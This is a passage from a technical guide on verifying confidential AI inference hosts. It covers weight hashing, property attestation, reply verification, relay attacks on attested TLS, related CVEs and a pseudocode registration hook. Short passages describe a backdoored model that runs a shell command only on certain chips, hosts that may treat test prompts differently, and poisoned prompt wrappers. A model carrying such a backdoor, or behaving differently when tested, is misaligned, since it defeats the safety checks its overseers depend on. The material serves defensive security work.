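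Some systems also link each reply to the weights. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the TEE hashes the weights once at startup and creates a signing key in its memory. The hardware attests to this key once, and the TEE then uses the key to sign a record of each reply that includes the model, the input and the system prompt. *KNOX* (2026) uses a similar key for AI agents that combine several models. Its verifier checks a weights hash for every model, including the one that judges whether the agent followed the rules.

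### What can change after the hash

The same weights can give very different replies depending on how the server uses them. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that an attestation cover the weights, the serving code, the sampling settings and any rules that steer or filter the output, together with a timestamp. The table lists common ways to change a model's behaviour without changing the original weights file.

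| Change | Effect | How to measure or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | A small file of extra weights modifies the model | Hash each adapter as it loads, or block adapters |
| Quantisation | The server stores weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but can lower quality | Hash the compressed file, or fix the precision in the measured configuration |
| System prompt | Instructions placed before the user's text steer the reply | Hash the prompt, and sign the hash with each reply if prompts vary |
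| Sampling settings | The server picks the next word differently | Fix defaults and limits in the measured configuration |
| Code fetched at run time | A download adds new behaviour | Block downloads, or accept only listed digests |
| Live weight updates | An administrator replaces the model without a restart | Remove the function, or record each new digest |

The importance of sampling settings is easy to underestimate. A model scores each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the server uses the scores and its sampling settings to choose one. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the server from choosing the most likely tokens. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, although nothing was wrong with the weights. Kang and colleagues also found unchecked generation settings, among other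 faults, in their audit of six attested systems.

For system prompts, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tests a program that hashes the prompt wrapper, the fixed text around a user's request, before each use and compares the result with a reference hash. The program blocked modified wrappers in a controlled deployment. But if an attacker tampered with the wrapper before the operator calculated the reference hash, the altered wrapper would pass the check every time.

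Code fetched at run time is a problem in live services too. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* describes a gateway that Venice, a reseller of AI models, uses for encrypted prompts. The gateway, which ran in an enclave operated by Phala, built its code at boot from a persistent cache instead of running a fixed, measured program. A verifier could check the build instructions, but not the exact code they produced.

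A live weight update caused damage at NEAR AI, which serves models from confidential VMs. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the serving program SGLang has a weight-update function that runs data it receives as code. An administrator password is meant to protect this function, but NEAR AI never set one. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker reached one of SGLang's administrator functions through a second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy, and ran malicious code. Evidence recorded at startup can't reveal such an attack. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have observed requests on the affected server on 8 November, including confidential ones.

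A model's behavior can also depend on the type of chip it runs on. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that stayed dormant on an NVIDIA GPU but ran a shell command on Apple silicon, with identical weights. The experiment shows that the result of a safety test on one type of hardware may not hold on another. It isn't evidence that ordinary models change this much between chips, because the researchers trained this one to exploit tiny differences in how the chips round numbers. A fleet operator can use the GPU evidence to restrict each model to the hardware it was tested on.

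### What a hash doesn't show

A digest is only an identifier, a point Imamura credits to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble. This applies to everything in the chain so far. If a company supplies both a closed program and its reference value, a match shows only that the company's program is running, and that program could still send every prompt to a third party.

Published source code lets outsiders look for such behaviour, but they also have to know that the running program came from that source. With a reproducible build, they can check this by compiling the source themselves and comparing the hashes. For the many programs that don't build reproducibly, Imamura suggests an attestable build, a method from Hugenroth and colleagues (2025). The compiler runs inside a TEE, and the hardware signs a statement that links the hash of the source to the measurement of the finished program. The verifier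 has to trust the compiler and the TEE, but doesn't have to repeat the build.

Somebody still has to read the source, and NEAR AI's case shows that reviewers can miss flaws. The company teemoon had reviewed every NEAR AI image since July. Its reviewers noted in August that SGLang's control functions needed no password, and in September that only the proxy kept outsiders away from them. They missed both the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy. According to Miller, a 2025 audit of dstack, the framework under both NEAR AI's and Phala's systems, is the only professional audit this software has had.

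A formal proof can rule out certain faults in every possible run of a program, including runs that a reviewer wouldn't think of. Kang presents two designs, Verity and Bastion. Verity serves Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Its proofs show that a successful reply depends only on the current request and the approved model, so it can't contain, for example, data from another customer's request. They also show that the reply returns through the encrypted channel of the client who sent the request. Bastion uses the compiled file of an existing program, llama2.c. Its proof shows that the file can't create, change or delete other files, and can write output only to one private pipe. The proof holds for any weights in the supported Llama-2-7B format.

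The proofs and the attestation depend on each other because a proof covers one specific program and the measurement shows that the host runs that program. llama2.c is tiny compared with SGLang or vLLM, whose developers change them frequently. Operators of fleets that serve large models can't yet get this kind of assurance for their whole serving program, but they could first apply the method to a small component that handles unencrypted prompts, such as the proxy.

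### Properties of secret weights

If a company publishes its serving software but keeps its weights secret, its customers can check the weights' digest but learn nothing about the model from it. Property attestation addresses this by linking the digest to a fact about the model, such as a benchmark score.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a system for this on an Intel TDX server with an NVIDIA H100. It works as follows:

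1. Someone asks the model's owner to perform an operation, such as running a benchmark, and supplies a nonce.
2. A measured program in the VM reads and hashes the inputs.
3. The program runs the operation with the GPU, hashes the results and collects the GPU's signed evidence.
4. The program binds the name of the operation, the nonce and all the hashes to report data, and requests a quote.

For a benchmark, the inputs are the model *M*, its tokeniser *K* (which splits text into tokens) and the test questions *D*. The evidence contains

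H(*M*), H(*K*), H(*D*), H(score)

and the GPU's evidence. A verifier who also receives the score learns that the model with digest H(*M*) achieved it on those questions. The weights stay secret.

The system can also attest to training, fine-tuning and quantisation, and these statements can be linked through the models' digests. For example, if a host reports digest *d*₂, the owner can show one statement that the model with digest *d*₁ passed a safety benchmark and another that quantising it produced the model with digest *d*₂. The customer then knows that the compressed model came from one that passed the benchmark. But quantisation can change a model's behaviour, so a careful customer would also ask for a benchmark of the compressed model.

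Training programs read the records of a large dataset from an unprotected disk in random order, so an ordinary hash of the records would differ each time. PAL\*M instead turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers modulo a large prime, which gives the same result in any order. For example, with the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the prime 101, the product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 4. Each number also depends on the record's position in the dataset, so an attacker who swaps two records on the disk still changes the result.

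The table gives the measured overhead for Llama-3.1-8B, a model of about 15 gigabytes. The last column is the share of the total time that the measurements added.

| Operation | Without measurements | With measurements | Added share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, data in memory | 268.3 min | 268.8 min | 0.2% |
| Quantisation | 774 s | 813 s | 4.8% |
| MMLU benchmark, data on disk | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 11.2% |
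| Chat session of 50 prompts | 227 s | 256 s | 11.4% |
| Single inference | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 66.4% |

Two of these figures slightly exceed the "<11%" that the paper's abstract gives for common operations. The baseline also ran inside TDX, so the figures exclude the overhead of the confidential VM.

The single inference was slow because the program spent 27 seconds on measurements, mainly hashing the weights. A fleet host can avoid this delay by hashing the weights once at startup, though a 500-gigabyte file would still take about 15 minutes at the same speed. An operator could shorten this by splitting the file and hashing the pieces in parallel.

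Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works correctly, and they exclude side channels and physical attacks, such as swapping a GPU. They used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to verify that an attacker who controls the host can't forge the evidence. Their Tamarin model treats the VM and the GPU as a single unit, so the result doesn't cover attacks on the link between them.

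Imamura's design makes the audit a separate step. An auditing program runs in its own TEE, takes the secret weights and a public audit configuration, and produces a verdict. The hardware signs a certificate that links the weights' digest to the configuration and the verdict. When a host registers, the verifier compares the digest in the certificate with the one the measured loader reported. The company can use one certificate for any number of hosts, and each host needs only a way to attest to its weights' digest.

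The auditing program must be open to inspection, or customers would have to trust its author instead of the model's owner. The owner can also run many audits and show only the good results, so Imamura recommends that customers specify the audit configuration they require. If Intel, AMD or another chip maker withdraws its trust in the firmware that produced a certificate, somebody has to repeat the audit on an updated machine. Imamura also wants a neutral company to host the auditor, because cheap physical attacks can extract a TEE's signing keys.

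The cost of such an audit for a large model is not yet known. Imamura's prototype runs a security scanner on Python scripts inside Intel SGX. It doesn't test a language model, and the paper reports no timings. An earlier paper with a similar name, *Attestable Audits* (2025), ran AI benchmarks in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves at 2.2 times the cost of ordinary CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. PAL\*M's results suggest that a confidential GPU should reduce this cost considerably.

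Neither design can guarantee that a model will keep behaving as it did in a benchmark. CertiK's model would probably have passed an audit on an NVIDIA GPU, and a certificate would have accurately recorded that result.

### Checking the replies themselves

If someone alters weights in memory, or a bug corrupts the calculation, the startup digest stays the same but the replies may change. A verifier with its own copy of the model can look for such changes. It can't just rerun the prompt and compare the text, because GPUs add numbers in varying orders and so round the results differently. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model, set to always pick the most likely token, gave 80 different replies to the same prompt in 1,000 runs.

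*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's activations instead. Every 32 tokens, the host encodes the 128 largest activations from the last layer in 258 bytes. The verifier passes the prompt and reply through its own copy of the model and compares the results. This is faster than generating the reply because the GPU can process all the tokens at once. In tests with different GPUs and software, at most 28 of the 128 values differed in their exponent, the part of a number that gives its rough size. With a secretly added system prompt, at least 67 differed. The threshold was 38, and the method made no errors in these tests.

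TOPLOC is less reliable at detecting smaller changes. Ong and colleagues say that it may reliably distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit precision only when the host and the verifier have the same setup, and that slight changes to prompts or fine-tuned weights are much harder to detect. A host can also pass the check by writing the reply with a cheaper model and then running the real model over the text to produce valid activations, which costs less than generating the reply with the real model.

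Karvonen and colleagues address this problem with Token-DiFR, which checks the choice of each token. The server adds random noise to the tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier that knows the random seed can reproduce the noise. Suppose the model scores "cat" at 4.0 and "dog" at 3.6, and the noise is 0.2 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog". The totals are 4.2 and 4.5, so the server should pick "dog". If the reply contains "cat" instead, the verifier records a gap of 0.3. Rounding differences on an honest server change the choice only when two totals are almost equal, whereas a wrong model or setting produces larger gaps more often. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

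The method distinguished a 4-bit model's replies from the full model's almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting compression of the KV cache, where a server stores intermediate results, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model on mixed hardware, the standard method could not reliably detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness the server adds. The host does no extra work and sends no extra data.

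Both methods suit a gateway operator who already has the weights. The operator could send a new host some test prompts before admitting it and check the replies. However, a host that recognises the tests could treat them differently from real requests. A targeted attack would be even harder to find. In the Eclypsium demonstration, the researchers changed a model's estimate for one event, and prompts on other topics might never reveal the change.

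*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system for customers of a closed model, who don't have the weights. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule. The commitment fixes this data without revealing it. After each reply, a background program proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation match the commitment. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary CPU.

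If a fraction σ of the calculation is wrong, *k* random samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)^*k*. At the default σ of 0.5 and with 105 samples, this probability is 2^−105. A dishonest company could keep trying for a lucky set of samples, but even 2^64 attempts would succeed with a probability of at most about 2^−41. At this default, a company could also skip just under half of the calculation and still pass. Song argues that realistic ways of cheating, such as using a cheaper model, affect far more than half. Lowering σ to 0.1 requires about 6.6 times as many samples, and the resources needed for the proof rise roughly in proportion.

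Producing such a proof already takes a long time. A proof for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds on a GPU, under the weaker of two security settings. A test with a 30-billion-parameter model took only 1.5 seconds, but it covered one part of the full proof and made some of the weights public. Song also says the mathematical argument that the faster version doesn't leak secret information is unfinished.

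| Method | What the verifier needs | Cost | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Weights, full prompt, saved activations | About 8 bytes and 0.26 ms per token for the host (13B model); one pass through the model for the verifier | Text from a cheaper model, small changes |
| Token-DiFR | Weights, full prompt, random seed, settings | Nothing extra for the host; one pass through the model for the verifier | Very small changes on mixed hardware |
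| FlashProve-Next | Published commitment, request, reply, proof | Minutes of GPU time for a tiny model; milliseconds to verify some proofs | Changes below the threshold |

None of these methods needs a TEE, so they could also help with chips that lack one. But a host can run the right model, produce valid proofs and still sell copies of the prompts. To protect privacy, a gateway also needs evidence about the software that handles the prompts.

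## Linking the evidence to the network connection

The hook must also verify that the machine described by the evidence is the one at the other end of the connection. Suppose a partner wants to register a host with a tampered kernel and also owns a clean server with the approved software. When the hook sends a nonce, the tampered host forwards it to the clean server, receives a genuine quote and submits that quote as its own. This relay attack passes every check described so far, so the hook admits the tampered host and the gateway starts sending it users' prompts.

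### The cuckoo attack on TPMs

*Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) described this problem for TPMs and called it the cuckoo attack. In the paper's example, malware on a user's computer forwards all TPM messages to another machine, which the attacker physically holds. That machine's TPM has a genuine EK certificate, so the user trusts the infected computer and types secrets into it.

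Cutting the computer's network connection doesn't help. An attacker with physical access to a TPM can extract its private key and give the malware that key, along with a list of good PCR values. The malware can then imitate the TPM offline. Measuring the response time doesn't help either, because the TPMs of the time needed half a second or more to sign, long enough for a signal travelling at the speed of light to circle the Earth about four times.

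Parno wrote the problem out in predicate logic. Under one rule, a computer that claims to contain a certain TPM does contain it. When malware makes the claim, the rules imply that the computer is both trusted and untrusted. Parno proposes replacing this rule with a requirement that the user have either a hard-wired connection to the TPM or a statement from a trusted person about which TPM is in the machine, such as the manufacturer's barcode on the case.

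A fleet operator can use factory certificates and delivery notes to establish which TPM belongs to which server. If the registration hook expects the TPM of server 17 and receives a quote from another TPM, it can refuse the host. This works against an outsider who has broken into server 17. But a dishonest partner who owns server 17 can leave its software unmodified and use it to answer the nonces sent to a cheap computer next to it. To detect this, the hook needs evidence tied to the connection.

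### A public key in report data

Hosts and gateways normally communicate over TLS, the protocol that also protects websites. In a slightly simplified TLS 1.3 handshake:

1. The client picks a secret number *x* and sends *g*^*x*.
2. The server picks a secret number *y* and sends *g*^*y*. Both sides can now compute *g*^*xy*, from which they derive their encryption keys. An eavesdropper can't.
3. The server sends its certificate and signs the handshake so far with the certificate's private key.
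4. Each side sends a Finished message, which confirms that both have the same keys.

As a small example, let *g* be 2 and take remainders after division by 29. If *x* is 5, the client sends 2^5 mod 29 = 3. If *y* is 8, the server sends 2^8 mod 29 = 24. The client then computes 24^5 mod 29, the server computes 3^8 mod 29, and both get 7.

The usual defence against a relay uses the key from step 3. Software in the confidential VM generates a key pair (*sk*, *pk*) and puts H(*n* ‖ *pk*) in report data, where *n* is the hook's nonce. The hook checks the quote and uses the same *pk* to verify the handshake signature. The bad host can still fetch a quote from the clean server, but the hash in that quote includes the clean server's *pk*, and the bad host can't sign its own handshake with the hook without the matching *sk*.

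The quote proves that software in a genuine VM reported *pk*, and the handshake proves that the machine on the connection has *sk*. The two are certain to be the same machine only if *sk* exists nowhere outside the VM. The processor doesn't check this, since it signs report data without interpreting it. An operator may have installed the key from outside, or a bug in the serving program may have leaked it. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko et al., 2026) adds that a cloned VM or a faulty random number generator can produce a predictable key. The paper cites a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which sometimes returned poor random numbers while signalling success.

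In the toy example, an attacker who has *sk* can pick a new secret *y* of 9 and send 2^9 mod 29 = 19 to the hook. The attacker can compute the new shared secret, which is 21. The attacker signs this handshake with *sk* and forwards the nonce to the real VM. The VM's quote passes because neither *n* nor *pk* depends on *y*. The attacker can then read everything the hook encrypts.

On a host with only a TPM, the hash of the key can go in the quote's nonce field. This gives much weaker protection because an administrator on an ordinary server can usually copy *sk* from memory and have the TPM sign any nonce.

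### Before, during or after the handshake

Protocols that combine TLS with attestation are called attested TLS. They differ in when the hardware signs the evidence.

| Timing | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | The server puts ready-made evidence in its certificate | The evidence may be out of date |
| During the handshake | The client sends a nonce in its opening message, and the server answers with evidence in its certificate | The keys for application data don't exist yet |
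| After the handshake | The two sides exchange nonce and evidence over the finished connection | Data can flow before the check unless the software holds it back |

Intel's RA-TLS uses the first approach in the table. The server generates a TLS key inside the TEE and puts the evidence for that key in a certificate, which it usually signs itself. Since the client doesn't supply a nonce, an attacker may be able to replay old evidence. Sardar (2025) also points out that evidence generated before the handshake doesn't show whether the software is intact at run time.

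Attestation during the handshake adds a fresh nonce and avoids a separate exchange. Attestation afterwards can use exported keying material, a value that both sides derive from their connection's secrets. The server includes this value, *e*, in report data. If a bad host relays the hook's challenge to the clean server, its connections to the hook and to the clean server have different values of *e*. The clean server's quote therefore doesn't match the value that the hook computes, even if the host has stolen *sk*.

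Sardar's *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (April 2026) recommends this approach and reports no known attacks on it, although work on a formal proof was still under way. Sardar also co-authored a proposed standard for attestation after the handshake.

### Diversion attacks

Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, led two formal analyses of attested TLS with the program ProVerif. The user describes a protocol, the attacker's abilities and a property that should hold, and ProVerif tries to prove the property or find a sequence of messages that breaks it. It treats the cryptography as perfect except where the user specifies otherwise, so it finds faults in a protocol's design but not in its code.

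The earlier analysis, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, AsiaCCS 2026), found diversion attacks on RA-TLS and on an IETF draft for attestation during the handshake. Both protocols send evidence in place of an ordinary certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker on the network can therefore redirect the connection to any other server that runs the same software in a TEE.

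An attacker who has extracted the attestation key of a single TEE anywhere in the world can redirect connections to that TEE and read them, although redirection to a sound server may do little harm. A hook that accepts any genuine processor is therefore only as safe as the worst-protected processor of that type. To prevent this attack, the hook must also check the server's identity, using an ordinary certificate or an inventory of chip identifiers.

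### Seven failed bindings

The later analysis looked for relay attacks in a version of the protocol with the diversion problem fixed. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) define the property they want roughly as follows: if a client accepts evidence on a connection with secret *a*, and the server produced that evidence on a connection with secret *b*, then *a* = *b*.

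The researchers tested this for three secrets. Level 1 is the shared secret *g*^*xy*. Level 2 is the client's handshake key, which encrypts its Finished message. Level 3 is the client's application key, which encrypts the data the client wants to protect. A protocol that reaches a higher level also reaches those below it. They tried seven values for report data, all for attestation during the handshake.

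| Contents of report data | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's AI system for WhatsApp, original version |
| Client's attestation nonce | – |
| Early exporter | – |
| Server's public key | – |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter | – |
| Attestation nonce, server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
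| Attestation nonce, server's public key, early exporter | An IETF draft |

*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), a message to the IETF's TLS mailing list, reports that none of them reached even level 1. The early exporter depends only on the client's opening message, so it can't cover the server's secret *y*.

If report data contains only a nonce, an attacker can copy the nonce into a request to a genuine server and submit the resulting evidence, without stealing any key. Including the server's public key in report data makes an attack harder, because the attacker then needs the private key *sk*. A fleet that still checks only a nonce therefore has a much more urgent problem than one that also checks a key.

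Sardar and colleagues propose changing the server's handshake signature to cover more of the connection, which would reach level 2. They doubt that attestation during the handshake can reach level 3 on its own. Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system and missed the relay attack, which Sardar attributes to the review's lack of formal methods.

### CVE-2026-33697 and the vendors' responses

The main public record of the flaw is NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, which covers Cocos AI, a platform for running AI workloads in confidential VMs. It lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both AMD and Intel processors, and no patch existed when it was published in March 2026. A redesign in version 0.7.0 did not remove the flaw because the hash in the report data was still not linked to the TLS session.

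Cocos AI's developers had already acknowledged the problem in February. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina explain that their software generates a new key pair and attestation report for every connection, but they concede that the protocol's security depends entirely on keeping the private key inside the TEE. They planned to adopt the level 2 repair and later explore attestation after the handshake.

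The timeline in Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues' September draft lists other responses. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its prototype on 22 July, and the IETF draft was withdrawn the next day. On 4 September, Privasys, another maker of confidential computing software, moved two of its TLS libraries to attestation after the handshake. The September draft still described both Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable.

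OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100835* (2026), from 27 September, describes how Contrast versions before 1.16.0 accepted a valid report from any machine with the expected software and firmware. An attacker who could intercept the traffic and extract secrets from one TEE machine could impersonate a Contrast service. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026), from 9 October, describes a Privasys product that put a nonce and a hash of the public key in report data, but nothing from the TLS session. Versions tdx-v0.2.43 and tdx-gpu-v0.6.27 fix this flaw. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108269* (2026) covers the matching client software before version 0.5.0, so operators have to update both the product and its client.

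There are fewer separate flaws than advisories. The September draft lists 14 entries, three of which describe the original Cocos AI flaw in different databases. Five more seem to cover one design fault in different Privasys programs. The entry with the highest score concerns a different problem, container images that Contrast's policies failed to detect. But one Cocos AI entry describes a verifier that could accept evidence with empty report data, which removes the link to the connection altogether, so an attacker wouldn't need a stolen key.

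### How serious is the flaw?

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues write that attestation during the handshake fails "even without physical access". This is consistent with the CVE entry, which requires an attacker to extract the private TLS key first but lists side channels and transient execution attacks as ways to do so, along with physical access. Transient execution attacks exploit traces of a processor's speculative work and can run as software. In September 2026, XCA's *Mior* demonstrated a software-only attack that lets a malicious hypervisor read the memory of an SEV-SNP VM. An attacker may therefore not need physical access, but does need the key to attack Cocos AI's main design.

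This requirement limits the practical effect of the flaw. An attacker who can read a VM's memory at any time can take the prompts or session keys directly, whatever the report data contains. Linking evidence to the session helps most when a key leaks once, through a bug or a careless backup, and the attacker wants to use it elsewhere. Cocos AI already limits how long a stolen key is useful by creating a new one for each connection. The same design would be far more dangerous in a system that kept one key for months.

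Sardar and colleagues compare the CVE's severity score of 7.5 with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for several attacks on TEE hardware, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is questionable because an attacker might need one of those hardware attacks to get the key before exploiting the CVE.

Vendors stress that the hardware's root of trust is intact. Van Lare (2026) makes this argument in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software. Van Lare recommends attesting the VM before any application session exists, giving it a secret only if it passes, and using that secret to set up the connection. A machine that never passed would have no secret to authenticate with.

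Van Lare is right that the researchers didn't break the processors' signatures, and the proposed order is sensible. But the secret still has to reach the right VM. If the verifier encrypts it to a public key from the evidence, an attacker with the matching private key can decrypt it. Diversion to another location, which Van Lare says becomes impossible, is still possible unless the verifier restricts which machines may receive the secret, because a genuine TEE elsewhere with the approved software would also pass.

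### A safe order of messages

A registration hook can combine attestation after the handshake with a credential that the host receives only if it passes:

1. **Connect.** The host opens a TLS connection to the hook and checks the hook's certificate. The hook doesn't yet trust the host.
2. **Challenge.** The hook sends a fresh nonce *n* over this connection.
3. **Attest.** An agent in the VM generates a key pair (*sk*, *pk*) and gets the connection's exported value *e* from its own TLS software. It puts H(*n* ‖ *e* ‖ *pk*) in report data and requests a quote, which it sends over the same connection. If the server has GPUs, the hash also covers their reports.
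4. **Verify.** The hook recomputes the hash with its own values of *n* and *e*, and then carries out its other checks. If anything fails, it closes the connection.
5. **Issue.** The hook signs a short-lived certificate for *pk* and adds the host to the registry. Only now may the host receive secrets such as the decryption key for the weights.

If the bad host from the start of the section tries a relay, it must open its own connection to the clean server. The agent there calculates *e* for that connection, so the hook's check fails. The agent must never accept *e* from a caller, or the bad host could ask for a quote with the right value. As with the GPU reports, the approved image must also let only the agent request quotes.

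The bad host could instead relay the encrypted messages without decrypting them. The connection then ends in the clean VM, which receives the certificate. The bad host can delay or block the traffic but can't read it.

When the gateway connects to a host, it should require a TLS connection that ends inside the VM and uses the certificate for *pk*. If it only looks up the host's address in the registry, it will send prompts to whatever machine answers at that address. Ending TLS in a proxy on the host's ordinary operating system would expose the prompts to the host's administrator.

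After registration, protection again depends on *sk*. An attacker who steals it can impersonate the host until the certificate expires, which is why the lifetime is short. The gateway can also demand new evidence on each connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TLSLatch, a system that does this without changing the serving program or its TLS software. An agent in the VM puts a hash of the server's *g*^*y* in the evidence, and an agent on the client's side holds back outgoing data until it has checked that hash. In the toy example, the check would fail because the genuine quote would cover 24, but the client would have received 19 from the attacker.

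In tests on Hygon processors, a Chinese brand with its own confidential VMs, TLSLatch completed small requests in 57 to 66% less time than a design that wraps one encrypted connection in another. Gu, Chen and colleagues prove that a stolen certificate key isn't enough to read requests if the VM's kernel, TLS software and agent are sound. The proof doesn't cover resumed TLS sessions, which skip part of the handshake, so a gateway would have to turn off session resumption. Sardar and colleagues tested seven values for report data, but not the one TLSLatch uses.

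Linking evidence to a connection does not stop an attacker who forges quotes with a stolen hardware key, and a genuine processor in an unknown building will pass every step above. If the cloud provides a chip identifier, the hook should therefore also compare it with the operator's inventory in step 4.

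## Checking the evidence in a registration hook

When a host answers the challenge, the hook receives a CPU quote, a report from each GPU, an event log and a public key. The host may be hostile, so the hook has to compare this evidence with values from its own records and refuse the host at the first failure.

### Ten checks in order

This pseudocode is for a TDX host with several GPUs. "Require" means the hook refuses the host if the condition is false. `conn.e` is the value the hook exports from its own end of the TLS connection. `want` is the operator's record for the server name the host gives.

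```
challenge(conn):
    conn.n = 32 random bytes
    conn.deadline = now + 2 minutes
    send conn.n

register(conn, ev):
 1  n = conn.n;  delete conn.n
    require n exists and now < conn.deadline
 2  for the CPU quote and each GPU report:
        require valid signature, chain to a stored root,
                no revoked certificate
 3  g = H(all GPU reports)
    require report_data = H(n ‖ conn.e ‖ ev.pk ‖ g)
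    require n in every GPU report
 4  require debug off in the VM and in every GPU
 5  require tcb_policy(quote, today) = accept
 6  require MRTD in reference values
    require replay(ev.log) = RTMR0 to RTMR3
    require every boot event in reference values
 7  require GPU identities = want.gpus, with no repeats
    require approved GPU firmware, confidential mode on
 8  require approved image digest
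    require weights digest = digest for want.model
 9  require platform identity = want.platform
    require no live entry with this platform or these GPUs
10  record the evidence, the result and the policy version
    issue a short-lived certificate for ev.pk
    add the host to the registry
```

The server's name is unverified until the hook compares the hardware with the operator's record in steps 7 and 9. An attacker may have written the log, so checking signatures before parsing it also protects the hook. An attacker then needs genuine hardware to reach the parser.

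| Step | Threat it mainly stops | What could pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nonce | Altered server | Good evidence from before the alteration |
| 2. Signatures and revocation | Impostor | Evidence signed with a home-made or revoked key |
| 3. Report data | Impostor, altered server | A clean machine's quote, or another machine's GPU reports |
| 4. Debug mode | Hostile operator | A VM whose memory the host can read |
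| 5. TCB policy | Hostile operator | A processor with a known hole in its protection |
| 6. Measurements | Altered server, hostile operator | A changed kernel, or an image that lets the owner log in |
| 7. GPUs | Hostile operator | Prompts on an unprotected GPU |
| 8. Digests | Wrong model | Last month's weights on sound hardware |
| 9. Inventory | Impostor | A genuine processor in an unknown building, or one server under two names |
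| 10. Certificate and record | Impostor | Any machine that later answers at the host's address |

In step 9, the hook may find an old entry for a host that has crashed and come back. It can test whether the old entry still responds and replace it if it doesn't. Steps 9 and 10 must run as a single transaction. Otherwise two VMs on one server could register at the same moment, and each would pass before the other appeared in the registry.

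On an AMD host, step 5 compares the reported TCB with a minimum version, and step 6 uses the launch measurement. A host with only a TPM has no confidential VM, so its registration skips steps 4 and 5.

### An eight-GPU host that passes

Suppose a partner installs a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, all assigned to one TDX VM. The operator's record lists the server's platform identity, the eight GPU identities and the model it should run. To keep the numbers small, let the hash in step 3 be

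report data = (*n* + 3*e* + 5*pk* + 7*g*) mod 101

with *n* = 14, *e* = 20, *pk* = 33 and *g* = 8. The sum is 295, which leaves a remainder of 93. The GPU version numbers in the table come from a sample token that Intel publishes for its attestation service.

| Step | Evidence from the host | Comparison by the hook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer after 9 seconds | Within the 2-minute limit |
| 2 | One Intel chain, eight NVIDIA chains | All valid, nothing revoked |
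| 3 | Report data is 93 | The hook also calculates 93 |
| 4 | Debug off in the VM and all eight GPUs | As required |
| 5 | TCB status UpToDate | Accepted |
| 6 | MRTD and an event log | MRTD approved, log replays, every boot event known |
| 7 | Eight identities, driver 590.48.01, VBIOS 97.00.D9.00.35 | Same eight as in the record, versions approved |
| 8 | Digests of the container image and weights | Both match the assigned model |
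| 9 | Platform identity | Matches the record, no live entry |

The hook stores the evidence and the version of the policy it applied, issues a certificate valid for, say, an hour, and adds the host to the registry. If someone later finds a flaw in a kernel version, the stored evidence shows which hosts booted it.

Intel's sample token doesn't have a separate field for confidential mode. An operator can also have measured software on the host check the mode. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which a program in the attested image checks that each GPU is in production confidential mode and passes attestation, and vLLM starts only if the program succeeds. Users of that system rely on the program instead of checking GPU evidence themselves. A registration hook should still check that evidence, because the operator also wants to know which GPUs are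 in the server.

### Three hosts that fail

**A reused nonce.** An attacker recorded the host's complete evidence on Monday, when *n* was 52, *e* was 45, *g* was 60 and the quote's report data was 65. On Wednesday the attacker alters the kernel, opens a new connection and submits Monday's evidence. The hook puts its own *n* = 14 and *e* = 20 into the formula with the submitted *pk* and *g*, and gets 53 instead of 65, so step 3 fails.

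A common mistake would be to read the nonce from the host's message and check only that the hook had issued it at some point. If the report data also left out *e*, Monday's evidence would pass. The pseudocode avoids this by keeping the nonce with the connection and deleting it on first use. This also lets several copies of the hook run side by side without sharing a list of used nonces.

Suppose a host submits good reports for seven GPUs and leaves out the eighth, which is in ordinary mode. Every signature is valid, and the token's overall result is "true". Intel's sample policies for checking "every GPU" also pass, because they check only the GPUs in the token. Step 7 fails because the operator's record lists eight identities and the token has seven. It would also fail if the host submitted one GPU's report twice, although a simple count would reach eight.

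The innocent explanation may be that a GPU has broken. The operator could then change the record to seven GPUs, but only after making sure that the VM can't use the eighth. The hook can't detect which devices are attached, so it relies on the approved agent to find them all. The C version of Intel's evidence-collection software stops with an error if the system has even one unsupported GPU. The Go version, according to its documentation, collects evidence from all supported GPUs, so an unsupported one might go unreported.

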